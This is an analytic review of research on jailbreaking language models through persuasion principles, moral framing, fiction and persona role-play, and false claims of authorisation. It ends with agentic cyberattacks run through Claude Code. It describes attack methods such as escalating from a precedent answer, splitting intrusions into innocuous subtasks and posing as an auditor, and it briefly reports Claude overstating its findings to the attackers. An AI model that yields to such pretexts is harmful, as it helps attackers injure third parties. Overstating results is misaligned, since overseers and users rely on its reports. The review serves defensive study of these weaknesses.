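*How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) lists 40 persuasion techniques drawn from psychology, communication, sociology and marketing. Some involve made-up justifications, such as a false claim to be an expert, which the paper classes as misrepresentation. Others, such as compliments, favours and threats, give no reason to think the request is acceptable.

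The researchers trained a version of GPT-3.5 to rewrite harmful requests with any technique on the list. They tested an ordinary GPT-3.5 on 33,600 rewritten versions of 42 requests that it refused in plain form. Logical argument and endorsement by an authority were among the most effective techniques, succeeding more than 60% of the time in some categories of harm. Threats were generally less effective. The best technique also depended on the subject. Logical argument, for example, worked well for unauthorised legal practice but less well for political campaigning.

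The headline result comes from a second test with 50 harmful requests. For each request, the researchers tried 40 techniques one at a time, each in a new conversation, until the model gave an answer with the highest possible harm score. Within ten trials, each a full pass through the techniques, they succeeded with 92% of the requests on Llama 2 and GPT-4 and 94% on GPT-3.5.

Ten trials allow 400 prompts per request. If every prompt had the same independent chance s of success, a very small s would be enough:

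1 − (1 − s)^400 = 0.92, so s ≈ 0.6%

This is only an illustration, because requests differ in difficulty and attacks on GPT-4 succeeded sooner, with 88% of the requests succeeding within three trials. But it shows why the 92% reflects a persistent attacker's success rate rather than the strength of any one appeal. Some rewritten prompts were also milder than the originals, such as requests for a general description instead of instructions, which may account for part of the effect. Claude 1 and Claude 2 answered none of the 50 requests within three trials, so susceptibility already varied greatly between developers.

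### Seven principles with matched controls

Later work measured single appeals more carefully. Robert Cialdini, the psychologist who set out well-known principles of persuasion in his book *Influence*, joined a team at the Wharton School to test seven of them on models. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary study, tested whether GPT-4o mini would comply with requests to insult the user or explain how to make lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. Across 28,000 conversations, the principles raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%. For the authority principle, the team cited a 1966 experiment in which nurses followed improper medical orders more often when a telephone caller claimed to be a physician.

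The main study appeared in the journal PNAS in May 2026. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning switched on. They asked how to make six regulated substances: an anabolic steroid, an opioid, a stimulant, a barbiturate, a benzodiazepine and a precursor chemical. For each principle, they wrote a persuasive prompt and a control of similar length, tone and context that left the principle out. They ran every combination 500 times:

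3 models × 6 substances × 7 principles × 2 versions × 500 runs = 126,000 conversations

A language model graded the answers as no, partial or full compliance. Refusals counted as no compliance, answers that named reagents but withheld key details such as quantities or temperatures counted as partial, and answers that gave such details counted as full. Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, reports that the grades correlated at about 0.73 with those of two human raters who checked 70 conversations. Dolan describes the compliance rate as the share of conversations in which the models complied "in some capacity", so it appears to include partial compliance. Because the scale measures how specific an answer is, an answer graded as full compliance can still contain chemistry that would not work.

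Overall, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. The second column describes the difference between the two versions in the team's published examples.

| Principle | What the persuasive version changed | Control | Persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A famous scientist asks, not a stranger | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | The model has already answered an easier, related question | 47% | 83% |
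| Liking | The user praises the model's explanations | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | The user has put more effort into notes for the model | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity | Time appears to be running out | 54% | 63% |
| Social proof | Other students are said to look for different approaches | 57% | 76% |
| Unity | The model's sister asks, not a stranger | 23% | 45% |

Compliance rose for all three companies' models under every principle, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. The size of the increase varied widely. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with the steroid request 6% of the time when a stranger asked and 66% when a sister did. That increase of 60 percentage points is nearly three times the average for unity.

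The study is narrower than its number of conversations suggests. It tested each principle with one pair of prompts, adapted to six substances. Running one prompt 500 times gives a precise compliance rate for that prompt, but not for other ways of making the same appeal. Meincke and colleagues warn against treating the results as a ranking of the principles, because the effects depended heavily on how they worded each one. All three models are also among their makers' smaller models, so larger ones may respond differently.

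### Persuasion compared with simply asking

The control for commitment was just the question, and the models complied 47% of the time. That rate was higher than the rates for the persuasive versions of authority, liking, reciprocity and unity. Averaged over all seven principles, compliance with the persuasive prompts was only about 4 percentage points higher than with the plain question.

The matched controls show that replacing a stranger with a sister changes the model's response. But on average, mentioning a sister did not work better than simply asking, which is the comparison that matters to an attacker. In the unity prompts, compliance was 23% when a stranger approached a chemistry student and asked the question, and 45% when the student's sister asked, close to the 47% for the plain question. The stranger may have made the request seem more suspicious, in which case the sister only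 removed that effect.

Three of the persuasive versions beat the plain question: commitment by 36 points, social proof by 29 and scarcity by 16. The controls for social proof and scarcity already scored 57% and 54%, so part of the advantage in those two cases came from wording that the persuasive versions shared with their controls.

Supposedly neutral wording mattered even more in the preliminary study. GPT-4o mini answered the lidocaine question in 0.7% of the control conversations for commitment and 99.9% of those for liking. Because the controls varied so much, the average effect of persuasion depends on which neutral wordings the researchers chose.

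### Requests near the borderline

Before the main study, Meincke and colleagues tested every candidate substance and chose from those that the models sometimes refused and sometimes helped with. This was a sensible way to detect an effect, because compliance cannot rise above 100% and may not move visibly from 0%. In an earlier test on the larger GPT-4o, the persuasion principles raised compliance in only half of the conversations, and the rest showed floor or ceiling effects.

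The choice also means that the 16-point rise describes requests on which the models were already inconsistent. Suppose that persuasion adds a fixed amount b to the log-odds of compliance:

ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = ln(p / (1 − p)) + b

Here p is the chance of compliance without persuasion and p′ is the chance with it. The overall rates of 35.3% and 51.3% give b ≈ 0.66, meaning persuasion multiplies the odds of compliance by about 1.9. If the same b applied to a request that the model complied with 1% of the time, persuasion would raise the rate to only 1.9%.

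Real effects need not follow this formula. GPT-4o mini's compliance with the lidocaine request rose from 0.7% to 100% under commitment, and Zeng and colleagues got harmful answers from GPT-3.5 to requests that it always refused in plain form. We therefore can't tell from the main study how much persuasion would increase compliance with the requests that developers most want models to refuse, such as one for a nerve agent. Persuasion might hardly change compliance with some of these requests, while the right appeal might make models comply with others every time.

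### Commitment or precedent

Commitment had the largest effect of the seven. Salespeople call this method the foot in the door. A person who has agreed to a small favour tends to agree to a larger one, which psychologists attribute to a wish to act consistently. With the model, the user first asked about an easier, related substance, received a full answer, and then asked about the target substance.

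The earlier answer may have acted as a precedent. A language model learns from the conversation it is continuing, and this one already contained an example of the assistant explaining how to make a similar substance. The model may also have inferred from the first exchange that the user was studying chemistry, or that such questions were acceptable in this setting. None of these explanations requires anything like a wish to be consistent.

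In the published example of the reciprocity prompts, the user supplied instructions for the same easier substance, so the related chemistry was already in the conversation. Compliance was still only 24% in the control and 31% in the persuasive version, compared with 83% when the assistant had given the earlier answer. This comparison is rough, because the prompts differed in other ways and unsolicited drug instructions may look suspicious. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* similarly found that harmful answers affected models more when presented as the assistant's own behaviour than as a third party's writing.

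In *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks*, Alizadeh Noughabi, Serbanescu and colleagues (2025) tested the same seven principles. They had a model rewrite each harmful request as a single message with no earlier exchange, so commitment appeared only in the wording. Commitment ranked fifth or sixth of the seven principles in all six models. The models and requests differed from those in the Wharton study, but the contrast suggests that most of commitment's effect in that study came from the model having already answered an earlier question.

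General helpfulness earlier in the conversation is a less likely explanation, since Dai and Patel's harmless examples of compliance did little or nothing to make models comply with harmful requests. The similarity between the two questions probably matters. Researchers could test this by varying how closely the earlier question resembles the target. They could also compare the effect of the model's own answer with that of an answer written by another model and inserted in its place. Who wrote the answer should matter if the model is trying to be consistent with itself, but an answer from either source could serve as a precedent.

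A model should follow the precedent set by its first answer if that answer was right and the second substance is no more dangerous. But a user can exploit this consistency by asking a series of questions, each only slightly worse than the last.

### Social pressure and valid reasons

A user's claim to be a nurse would, if true, justify telling her what dose of a drug is toxic, but being a sister would not justify a sister's request for an anabolic steroid recipe. A famous scientist in a fictional scene, carefully prepared notes, and a deadline with no emergency behind it also don't justify answering a harmful request. The Wharton results show that compliance depends partly on social cues like these, which have no bearing on whether an exception applies. Developers never meant to teach exceptions for them, so the results don't show that models apply a legitimate exception too broadly.

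Social proof comes closest to a proper reason. If university courses commonly discuss a synthesis, the model's answer adds less to what a determined person could already learn. But both versions of that prompt mentioned university courses. The persuasive version added only that students commonly look for different approaches. This is a weak justification, yet compliance was 76% with it and 57% without it.

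"Authority" also covers several kinds of claim. In the main study it was the fame of a character in a scene, while in the preliminary one an expert had supposedly assured the user that the model would help. Neither is like a user claiming credentials, which made three of the four small models in the Swiss legal study refuse more often. Authority can also come from the rank given to the model. *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* (Burton, 2026) reports that AI agents given a lower status in simulated conversations were more likely to follow harmful requests. A finding about one kind of authority may not apply to the others, so a user's claim to be a doctor needs to be tested separately.

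### The "parahuman" explanation

Meincke and colleagues call the models' behaviour "parahuman", meaning it resembles human behaviour without requiring human feelings or experience. They suggest that models learn from text in which people defer to experts, return favours and treat relatives more leniently than strangers. Human raters then reward polite and cooperative answers, which may strengthen these habits. They present this as the most plausible account but say they do not know the exact cause.

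All seven pairs favoured the persuasive version, which suggests that persuasion raised compliance. If changes in wording moved compliance up or down at random, this would happen in only one in 128 studies. However, the researchers adapted their prompts to the models. They told Dolan that newer models sometimes detected a tactic and then complied much less, so the team had to make the time pressure less obvious. If they revised prompts that failed, the consistent direction is less surprising.

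The researchers report that telling a model that a survey of people supported doing something made it more likely to comply, but citing a survey of AIs had no effect. One possible explanation is that the model learned its social habits from people. Another is that it treats human opinion as better evidence of what is acceptable than AI opinion, which would be reasonable for a developer to teach.

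The sharp fall in compliance after a model notices a tactic is similarly ambiguous. The researchers point out that people resist persuasion when they recognise it. But safety training could also teach a model to treat flattery or false urgency as a sign of an attack, without any human-like resentment.

Some of the evidence fits the parahuman account poorly. In the preliminary study, the effects were about ten times as large as those typical of social science experiments, and a model that merely copied human habits should not be so much easier to persuade than people. The Wharton studies also did not test human participants on the same requests, so they cannot show how closely the models resemble people. Ordinary sensitivity to wording could explain part of the effect, since Uppaal and colleagues found that rewording a dual-use request without changing its meaning often changed whether the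 answer was safe.

Meincke and colleagues also argue that the susceptibility lies below the level of explicit reasoning, because persuasion worked with reasoning switched on. But they did not test the same models with reasoning switched off, so the study can't show whether reasoning weakened the effect, strengthened it or made no difference. Persuasion could even work through the reasoning, since models sometimes talk themselves into complying with excuses of their own. The effect was smaller in the newer models, at 16 points compared with about 39, but the requests and prompts changed along with the models, so this doesn't settle the question either.

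The parahuman account is most convincing for unity and liking, because these cues are purely social and ordinary text contains many examples of people responding to them. For commitment, the earlier answer is a simpler explanation. A stronger test would use dozens of wordings for each principle, include the plain question as a baseline, and give people the same prompts. It would also replace the sister with a neighbour or a colleague, to see whether compliance rises with closeness as the account predicts.

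### Moral appeals

Moral appeals are harder to dismiss than flattery because a good cause sometimes justifies an exception. Someone in danger may need advice on self-defence that a model would otherwise withhold. A false moral appeal uses the same kind of reason to support a request that no good cause could justify.

In *Moral Combat*, Khorramrouz, Wang and Levy (2026) used Moral Foundations Theory, which holds that people's moral judgements draw on a few basic values: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. Their system of AI agents presented harmful requests as serving one of these values and cited historical cases in which people had defended similar acts. They tested five models on 219 harmful requests from three benchmarks. Without this framing, four of the models refused every request and Grok-3 answered 10%.

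On a subset of 50 requests, the moral framing reportedly succeeded 66% of the time in a single run against GPT-4.1, the most resistant model, and 90% of the time against Llama 4. After five runs, between 92% and 100% of the requests had succeeded at least once, depending on the model. Many results varied from run to run, and with GPT-4.1, 58% of the requests succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

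The main problem with these figures is that a separate model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote every final response, using the original request and the tested model's drafts. A final response that was not a refusal therefore showed that DeepSeek-R1 had complied, but not necessarily that the tested model had.

Khorramrouz and colleagues also scored each draft from 1 to 10 on how well it fulfilled the original request. A score of 1 or 2 meant a refusal or an irrelevant answer, and a score of 7 or more meant a full answer.

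| Tested model | Average score of its own answer to the moral version | Requests that succeeded in all five runs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 7.12 | 66% |
| Grok-3 | 6.78 | 58% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.70 | 34% |
| Llama 4 | 4.24 | 68% |
| Phi-4 | 2.60 | 62% |

Phi-4's own answers came close to refusals on average, yet 62% of the requests succeeded every time. GPT-4.1's answers were much more useful to an attacker, but the final responses built on them failed far more often. The headline rates therefore don't reliably show which models complied with the moral appeal. The draft scores are better evidence, and they suggest that DeepSeek-V3.1 and Grok-3 gave substantial help while Phi-4 usually gave little. These scores are still approximate, because the moral version could drift away from the original request, which would lower the score of a compliant answer, and because the automatic grader's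 ratings correlated only moderately with people's, at 0.61.

It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the moral content, because rewriting a request also changes its vocabulary, length and apparent purpose. The Wharton team addressed this problem with matched controls. The right comparison here would be an equally thorough rewrite with no moral argument, along with a test of how often DeepSeek-R1 complies when given neutral background documents.

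In *Moral Combat*, Khorramrouz and colleagues suggest that models may be worse at recognising harm when a request appeals to values they emphasise less. On a standard questionnaire, all five models put the most weight on care and fairness, the values that the benchmark requests mostly violated. About 70% of the attacks appealed to liberty or authority. But the attack system chose each value for how plausibly it could justify the request, not for how often it succeeded, so the 70% figure reflects which justifications were easiest to construct. Testing the idea would require comparing success rates across values.

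Models don't always yield to moral argument. In Pattison and colleagues' study, they usually declined to help users get around rules that did not deserve obedience. The study used different requests and models from *Moral Combat*, but if both results hold up, a model could be too resistant to honest moral reasons and too easily persuaded by elaborate false ones. Training it to distrust all moral arguments would make it even more resistant to the honest ones.

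### Differences between models

Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues give the clearest evidence that different models respond to different appeals. They rewrote 520 harmful requests once for each of the seven principles and sent the rewrites to six open models. They counted an attack as successful if any of the seven versions worked. They tried each plain request only once, so the last column below gives the success rate expected from seven plain attempts if each succeeded independently at the single-attempt rate.

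| Model | Plain request | Any of seven persuasive versions | Seven independent attempts at the plain rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 19.4% | 71.7% | 78% |
| Llama 2 | 1.5% | 27.7% | 10% |
| Llama 3 | 20.0% | 45.8% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.1% | 30.4% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.4% | 66.0% | 81% |
| Phi-4 | 0.8% | 29.4% | 5% |

For Vicuna, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1, extra attempts alone could explain the whole increase, although the last column probably overstates the effect of repetition because a model may refuse some requests every time. For Llama 2, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, the increase is too large for extra attempts alone to explain, so the rewriting must have helped. Many of the successful answers contained little useful information. On a scale from 0 to 1 for harmful information, persuasive prompts averaged 0.07 for Llama 2 and 0.11 for Phi-4.

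The effectiveness ranking of the principles also differed between models. Authority was the most effective for Gemma 3 and Phi-4 but the least effective for Llama 3. Scarcity was the most effective for Vicuna, Llama 2 and Llama 3, and unity was the most effective for DeepSeek-R1. Every model received the same rewritten prompts, so differences in wording cannot explain the different rankings, but chance could explain some swaps between principles with similar scores. Reciprocity was the least effective for five of the six models and among the least effective in the Wharton study.

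Models also differ in how they respond to persistence. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which users repeated the same false statement throughout a conversation. Across seven models, the share of responses that affirmed the statement ranged from 0.08% to 12.3%. These were false statements of fact rather than harmful requests, so the rates don't directly measure how vulnerable the models are to jailbreaks.

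A safety test that uses only one kind of appeal can therefore rank models wrongly. A test based only on authority would make Llama 3 look more resistant to persuasion than it is. A developer who trained a model to resist appeals to famous names might leave it as vulnerable as before to a false deadline.

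## Requests framed as fiction or role-play

Crime novels describe murders, and historical fiction gives slave traders a voice. A model that refused to write such scenes would be of little use to novelists, so fiction is a legitimate exception to many harm norms. Unlike the exception for a nurse who asks about a toxic dose, this one doesn't depend on who is asking. Anyone may write a story, so a man who falsely claims to be a novelist when requesting a frightening murder scene gets only what he could have asked for without lying.

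Someone who falsely claims to be writing fiction benefits only if the scene contains information that works in real life. Readers of a poisoning scene need to believe that the killer knows her drugs, and a writer can convince them through the killer's calm manner or a colleague's suspicion. The exact dose adds little to the scene, and it would poison a real person whether it came from a novel or a textbook. The exception for fiction therefore covers depicting a crime but not giving working instructions for one.

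### Three devices

People use "role-play" to mean at least three devices. In the first, the user sets the request in a story, for example by asking for a chapter in which a nurse poisons a patient, which changes what kind of text the answer is. In the second, the user plays a character, such as a pharmacist in a game, which changes who seems to be asking. In the third, the user asks the model to play a character, such as a poisoner without scruples, which changes who seems to be answering. If the user stops presenting the pharmacist as fictional, the second device becomes an ordinary fabricated justification.

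Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found in *Many Are My Names* that Google's small model Gemma-3-4B represents the first and third devices differently. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state down into many separate features, to compare the model's default replies with stories it wrote and with replies it gave as a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog. At each of three layers, 24 to 44 of the features they kept were prominent in both the default and the role-played replies, but only one to seven were prominent in both the default replies and the stories. Features that bring out the assistant's identity or habits stayed partly active in role-play but were absent from stories in the middle and later layers.

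So when this model plays a character, it seems to keep part of the assistant and add to it, whereas characters in the stories it writes lack that part. The main findings also held in Llama-3.1-8B. But the personas were harmless and the users' messages were emotional rather than dangerous, so the study does not show whether role-play or fiction weakens harm norms more.

*Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (Morasso, Hameed and colleagues, 2026) studied characters played by the user. It tested an automated attacker that wrote requests from the viewpoint of invented people such as students and doctors. Combining these characters with a set of attack strategies raised the success rate against OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B from 57.7% to 97.3%. The strategies alone accounted for most of the increase, while the characters mainly increased the number of different prompts that worked.

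### Persona jailbreaks since 2023

Many early persona jailbreaks came from ordinary users, who shared them online. Shen and colleagues (2023) identified 131 communities that traded jailbreak prompts on platforms such as Reddit and Discord. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) lists the strategies that recurred in these prompts, including characters without restrictions, requests told as stories, and claims that the usual rules did not apply. Shah and colleagues (2023) published prompts that tell a model to take on a persona likely to go along with a harmful request.

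The best-known tricks work less well than they used to. Hussain tested ChatGPT's public website between March and May 2026 and found in a pilot that it often refused familiar jailbreak phrases, such as those announcing a special mode. In the main test, it gave substantial help with surveillance for 40 of 55 jailbreak prompts and 33 of 55 plain requests. The two sets covered different tasks, and Hussain had kept only strategies that worked in the pilot, so the difference does not measure how much the jailbreaks helped. However, the high rate for plain requests shows that many of these tasks needed no cover story.

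Open models have remained much more vulnerable to the 2023 persona prompts. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B on 1,100 combinations of persona and harmful question from Shah and colleagues' collection. The models gave harmful answers to 65.3% to 88.5% of them. Without the persona, the rate for the same kind of question was 0.5% to 4.5%. Another model graded the answers, and its judgments matched a human's in 91.6% of 200 cases, so grading errors cannot explain a gap this large.

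These rates may not apply to leading commercial models. All three models were mid-sized, none reasoned before answering, and the persona was in the system prompt rather than in a user's message.

### Drift from the assistant character

A pretrained model can continue a text in the voice of almost any character. Later training teaches it to answer as one character, the helpful and harmless assistant. Lu and colleagues argue that this training ties the model only loosely to that character. A prompt can move it towards another character, who may have no objection to causing harm.

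To test this, they had a model draw up a list of 275 roles, ranging from editor to ghost. Each of the three open models answered 240 questions in every role, under five different system prompts, and answered the same questions as itself. The researchers then subtracted averages of hidden states, as others had done to find the refusal direction, but contrasted characters instead of requests:

v = (mean of h over default answers) − (mean of h over fully role-played answers)

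The direction v is called the assistant axis. Roles such as consultant and reviewer lie near the assistant's end of the main dimension along which roles vary, and roles such as bard and ghost lie near the other end.

The direction also exists in models that have not had assistant training. When Lu and colleagues steered two such models towards the assistant end of this direction, the models more often described themselves as therapists, consultants or other helpful people. This suggests that developers build the assistant partly out of human characters that the model learned from its earlier training text.

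Steering the models towards the assistant end of the axis significantly reduced harmful answers to persona jailbreaks. In most cases, the models still engaged with the question but answered harmlessly. For example, when Llama was playing an eco-extremist and was asked how to disrupt businesses that damage the environment, it recommended vandalism and cyberattacks without steering. Once steered, it recommended boycotts and reporting violations to regulators instead.

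Distance from the assistant character only partly explains how often models give harmful answers. In another experiment, the researchers gave models a role and an unrelated question, then asked a harmful question in the next turn. The first answer's position on the axis correlated with the rate of harmful second answers at between 0.39 and 0.52, accounting for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. Models very rarely gave harmful answers when their first answer was near the assistant's end. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Leaving the assistant character seems to make harmful behaviour possible, and the new character then determines how likely it is.

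Models can also drift from the assistant persona when nobody is attacking them. Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to the persona when helping with code or writing, but drifted in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Requests to write in a particular author's voice also caused drift, so a novelist who wants a chapter edited is less likely to trigger it than one who wants the model to speak as the murderer.

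Danilov and colleagues found something similar when users expressed strong emotion to the default assistant. The models sometimes entered a theatrical state that normally accompanies role-play and stories. Gemma did so immediately, and Llama did so gradually over several turns.

The drift is reversible. A model's position on the axis depended much more on the user's latest message than on its previous position. In one conversation, Qwen played a broker who dealt in inside information. Questions about the broker's past moved Qwen away from the assistant end of the axis, and requests for practical explanations moved it back. After enough explanations, Qwen refused in half of the runs to answer a question about obtaining a fake passport, though it had consistently answered earlier unethical questions.

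A follow-up experiment on Qwen 3 32B, in *Where is the Mind?* (2026), found that the assistant character was active while the model wrote its own replies, but not while it read the user's messages. This suggests that the model takes up a character again each time it writes, perhaps using information stored from its earlier replies.

Chua and colleagues found that persona jailbreaks weaken a model's refusal signal but leave its harm signal high, which drift could explain. If refusing is tied to the assistant persona, a model playing a poisoner could still register a request as dangerous and answer it anyway. Chowdhury and colleagues found that automatically generated role-play prompts weakened refusal in the same way as the professional scenarios they wrote themselves. To test the drift explanation properly, researchers would need to measure the assistant axis and both signals during the same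 jailbreak.

### The remedy and its cost to role-play

Lu and colleagues also tried to prevent drift with activation capping, which keeps the model from moving too far from the assistant:

h′ = h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v has length 1, and τ is the lowest projection allowed. If τ is 2 and a hidden state has a projection of 0.5, the formula adds 1.5 along the axis. It leaves a state with a projection of 3 unchanged, whereas ordinary steering would have shifted both states. The researchers set τ at about the assistant's typical value and applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

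Capping reduced harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no loss of performance on four benchmarks. The researchers chose the settings using these same tests, so the results may slightly overstate the benefit. The reduction is also relative, so a 60% cut from starting rates between 65.3% and 88.5% would still leave harmful answers to between 26% and 35% of the prompts.

The benchmarks covered instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. None tested whether a capped model could still write a convincing villain, so the effect on ordinary role-play is unknown. There is reason to expect some harm, because the cap applies whenever a role takes the model below the assistant's typical value, whether the user is a novelist or an attacker. With the cap on, Qwen still agreed to play the corrupt broker, but it refused to answer the user's questions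 or suggested ethical alternatives. A developer would want that response to someone seeking real inside information, but it would not give a novelist the corrupt character they asked for.

Ordinary models already limit the characters they play to some extent. *ANIMASK* (2026) had six models play characters from forty stories and let the plots unfold again. The characters remained recognisable, but the plots moved away from the originals. Removing the character instructions at individual decisions showed that the model's default behaviour already covered most of what the character called for. Where the two conflicted, the default limited what the character did.

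This can be true even though persona jailbreaks have high success rates. Shah and colleagues designed their personas to make models comply with harmful requests, while the characters in *ANIMASK* came from existing books and scripts. A model could therefore be too restrained for honest storytellers and still comply with harmful requests when given a persona designed for that purpose. Capping would help against such personas but might make the model even more restrained for honest storytellers.

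### Raine v. OpenAI

Courts have not settled how responsible a developer is when its chatbot gives dangerous information to a vulnerable user, whatever purpose the user gave. *Raine v. OpenAI* raises this question. Matthew and Maria Raine filed the case in San Francisco in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), they allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods and drew him further into despair when a trusted person might have urged him to get help. Their *Complaint* (2025) makes seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death.

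In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) grouped the case with 11 others against OpenAI and paused them all until a judge was assigned. OpenAI had supported the grouping, and Matthew Raine had opposed it. By 1 December, the group had grown to 33 lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reported the same day that the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible.

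According to Focal News, OpenAI has argued in court filings that ChatGPT is a service and not a product. That classification would shield the company from the stricter standards of product liability. The families respond that choices such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety are design defects in a product. If the court agrees that ChatGPT is a product, its handling of fictional requests might also count as part of its design. A family could then argue that a chatbot is defective if it gives dangerous details to anyone who mentions a story. The negligence claims don't depend on strict product liability in the same way, so they could survive even if OpenAI wins this argument.

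### Lifting the answer out of the story

A practical test for all three devices is to take the answer out of the story and ask whether it would be harmful on its own. A correct toxic dose fails whether a fictional nurse mentions it or the model gives it while playing a poisoner, but a description of the nurse's shaking hands passes. The result doesn't depend on whether the user is really a novelist, so the test is hard to defeat with a lie. It resembles the training methods, covered later, that score answers by the harm they could do.

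The test works better for instructions than for speeches. A novel about extremism may need a recruiter whose speech is persuasive enough for readers to understand why a young man joins, but the same speech is propaganda outside the novel. A model can reduce the danger by writing the speech into a scene, with interruptions, doubts and a listener whose weaknesses the recruiter exploits. This often makes better fiction too, but some novels need the whole speech, which the test would wrongly reject.

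A user could also spread a request across a long story, asking for one technical detail per chapter, none of them dangerous alone, and combine them afterwards. To catch this, the model would have to apply the test to the whole conversation. It might then refuse a harmless detail in chapter twelve because of what it wrote in chapter three, which would be hard to explain to an honest novelist.

A made-up poison can serve a plot as well as a real one, but invented details are safe only if they are plainly fictional or would do no harm if someone believed them. A false "safe" dose of a real medicine would be useless to a poisoner but could injure a reader who trusted it.

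The test also leaves open who might be harmed. Most people can safely read a sympathetic account of a character's suicide, but it may endanger someone already at risk. Here the model does need to consider who is asking, and it should give more weight to signs of distress earlier in the conversation than to the statement that the request is for a story.

Finally, some role-play produces actions as well as text. A model that plays a fraudster in a game and has access to an email account could send a real message to a real person. OpenAI's instruction to treat side effects as real, even in an apparent simulation, fits this case because the person receives the email whether or not the model was playing a character.

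## False claims of authorisation in real use

Security testers and criminals use the same tools and take much the same steps, so often only the owner's permission separates their work. The exception for authorised testing matters most when the model is an agent, meaning that it can run commands or send messages as well as write text. If someone falsely claims to have permission, the agent may carry out the break-in for them, whereas someone who falsely claims to be a nurse gets only information that they still have to act on.

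Permission, unlike a profession, comes from a third party, the system's owner, who could confirm or deny it. But an agent usually has only its instructions to judge by.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and convinced Claude that it was doing defensive testing. Anthropic calls this role-play, but the operators presented their claims as true, so this was an ordinary fabricated justification.

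Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The operators picked the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting to breaking in, using stolen passwords and choosing which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work. These figures measure labour rather than importance, since the attack also depended on people choosing a victim and telling the lie, which took them very little time.

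The operators also disguised each attack by using software to split it into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked. Each task looked legitimate in isolation, and the instances of Claude that received them could not see the wider purpose. Anthropic describes the false identity as the key to getting Claude to take part, but it gives no comparison with the same tasks sent without the claim. It is unclear how much the lie contributed, because an instance asked only to check a password might have done so for someone who never mentioned testing.

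Anthropic attributes the eventual detection to the sustained nature of the attack, not to any suspicion on Claude's part. A security firm might plausibly run any one of the scans, but a long series of intrusions into dozens of unrelated organisations is harder to explain as legitimate work. Monitoring a whole account can reveal that pattern, which is hidden from an instance given a single task. Over the ten days after detection, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them and notified the affected organisations. Claude had also caused the attackers some trouble by overstating its findings and claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work.

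Security critics objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that other organisations could look for in their own systems. It also released no code samples or network records, so outsiders could not check the attribution or the estimate of 80 to 90%. Critics also asked why a Chinese state group would run a secret operation through an American company's service when capable Chinese models were available. That is a fair question about who was responsible, but the pretext would have been false whoever used it. Anthropic did not publish the prompts either, which is a more serious gap for judging how well the pretext worked.

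### Cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) documents several operations of similar size between December 2025 and August 2026, and concludes that the methods of the 2025 campaign have spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. A Russian espionage operation targeted more than 20 organisations, and a Chinese-speaking group, two of whose members were undergraduates, targeted about 50. This time Anthropic published indicators of compromise for several groups, which answers part of the earlier criticism. The report describes the tools, targets and workflows of the Russian and Chinese-speaking groups, but not what they told Claude about their purpose. The two cases are therefore comparable to the 2025 campaign in scale and automation, but add little evidence about false justifications.

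One intruder claimed to have collected bug bounties, which companies pay to people who report security flaws, from two companies the intruder had broken into and extorted. If that is true, the intruder could have honestly told Claude that companies paid them for security research. Other attackers ran Claude on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so their activity appeared under the customers' names. Anyone checking who owned the account would have credited the thieves with their victims' good standing.

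Criminals also teach one another to use this pretext. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reports research by the security company Cato Networks on a man who posted jailbreak methods on a Russian-language forum in March and was marketing an automated attack tool by June. One method was to establish the persona of a legitimate auditor before making the harmful request. The claims about how well his methods work come from his own advertising.

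### When the premise of an exercise is false

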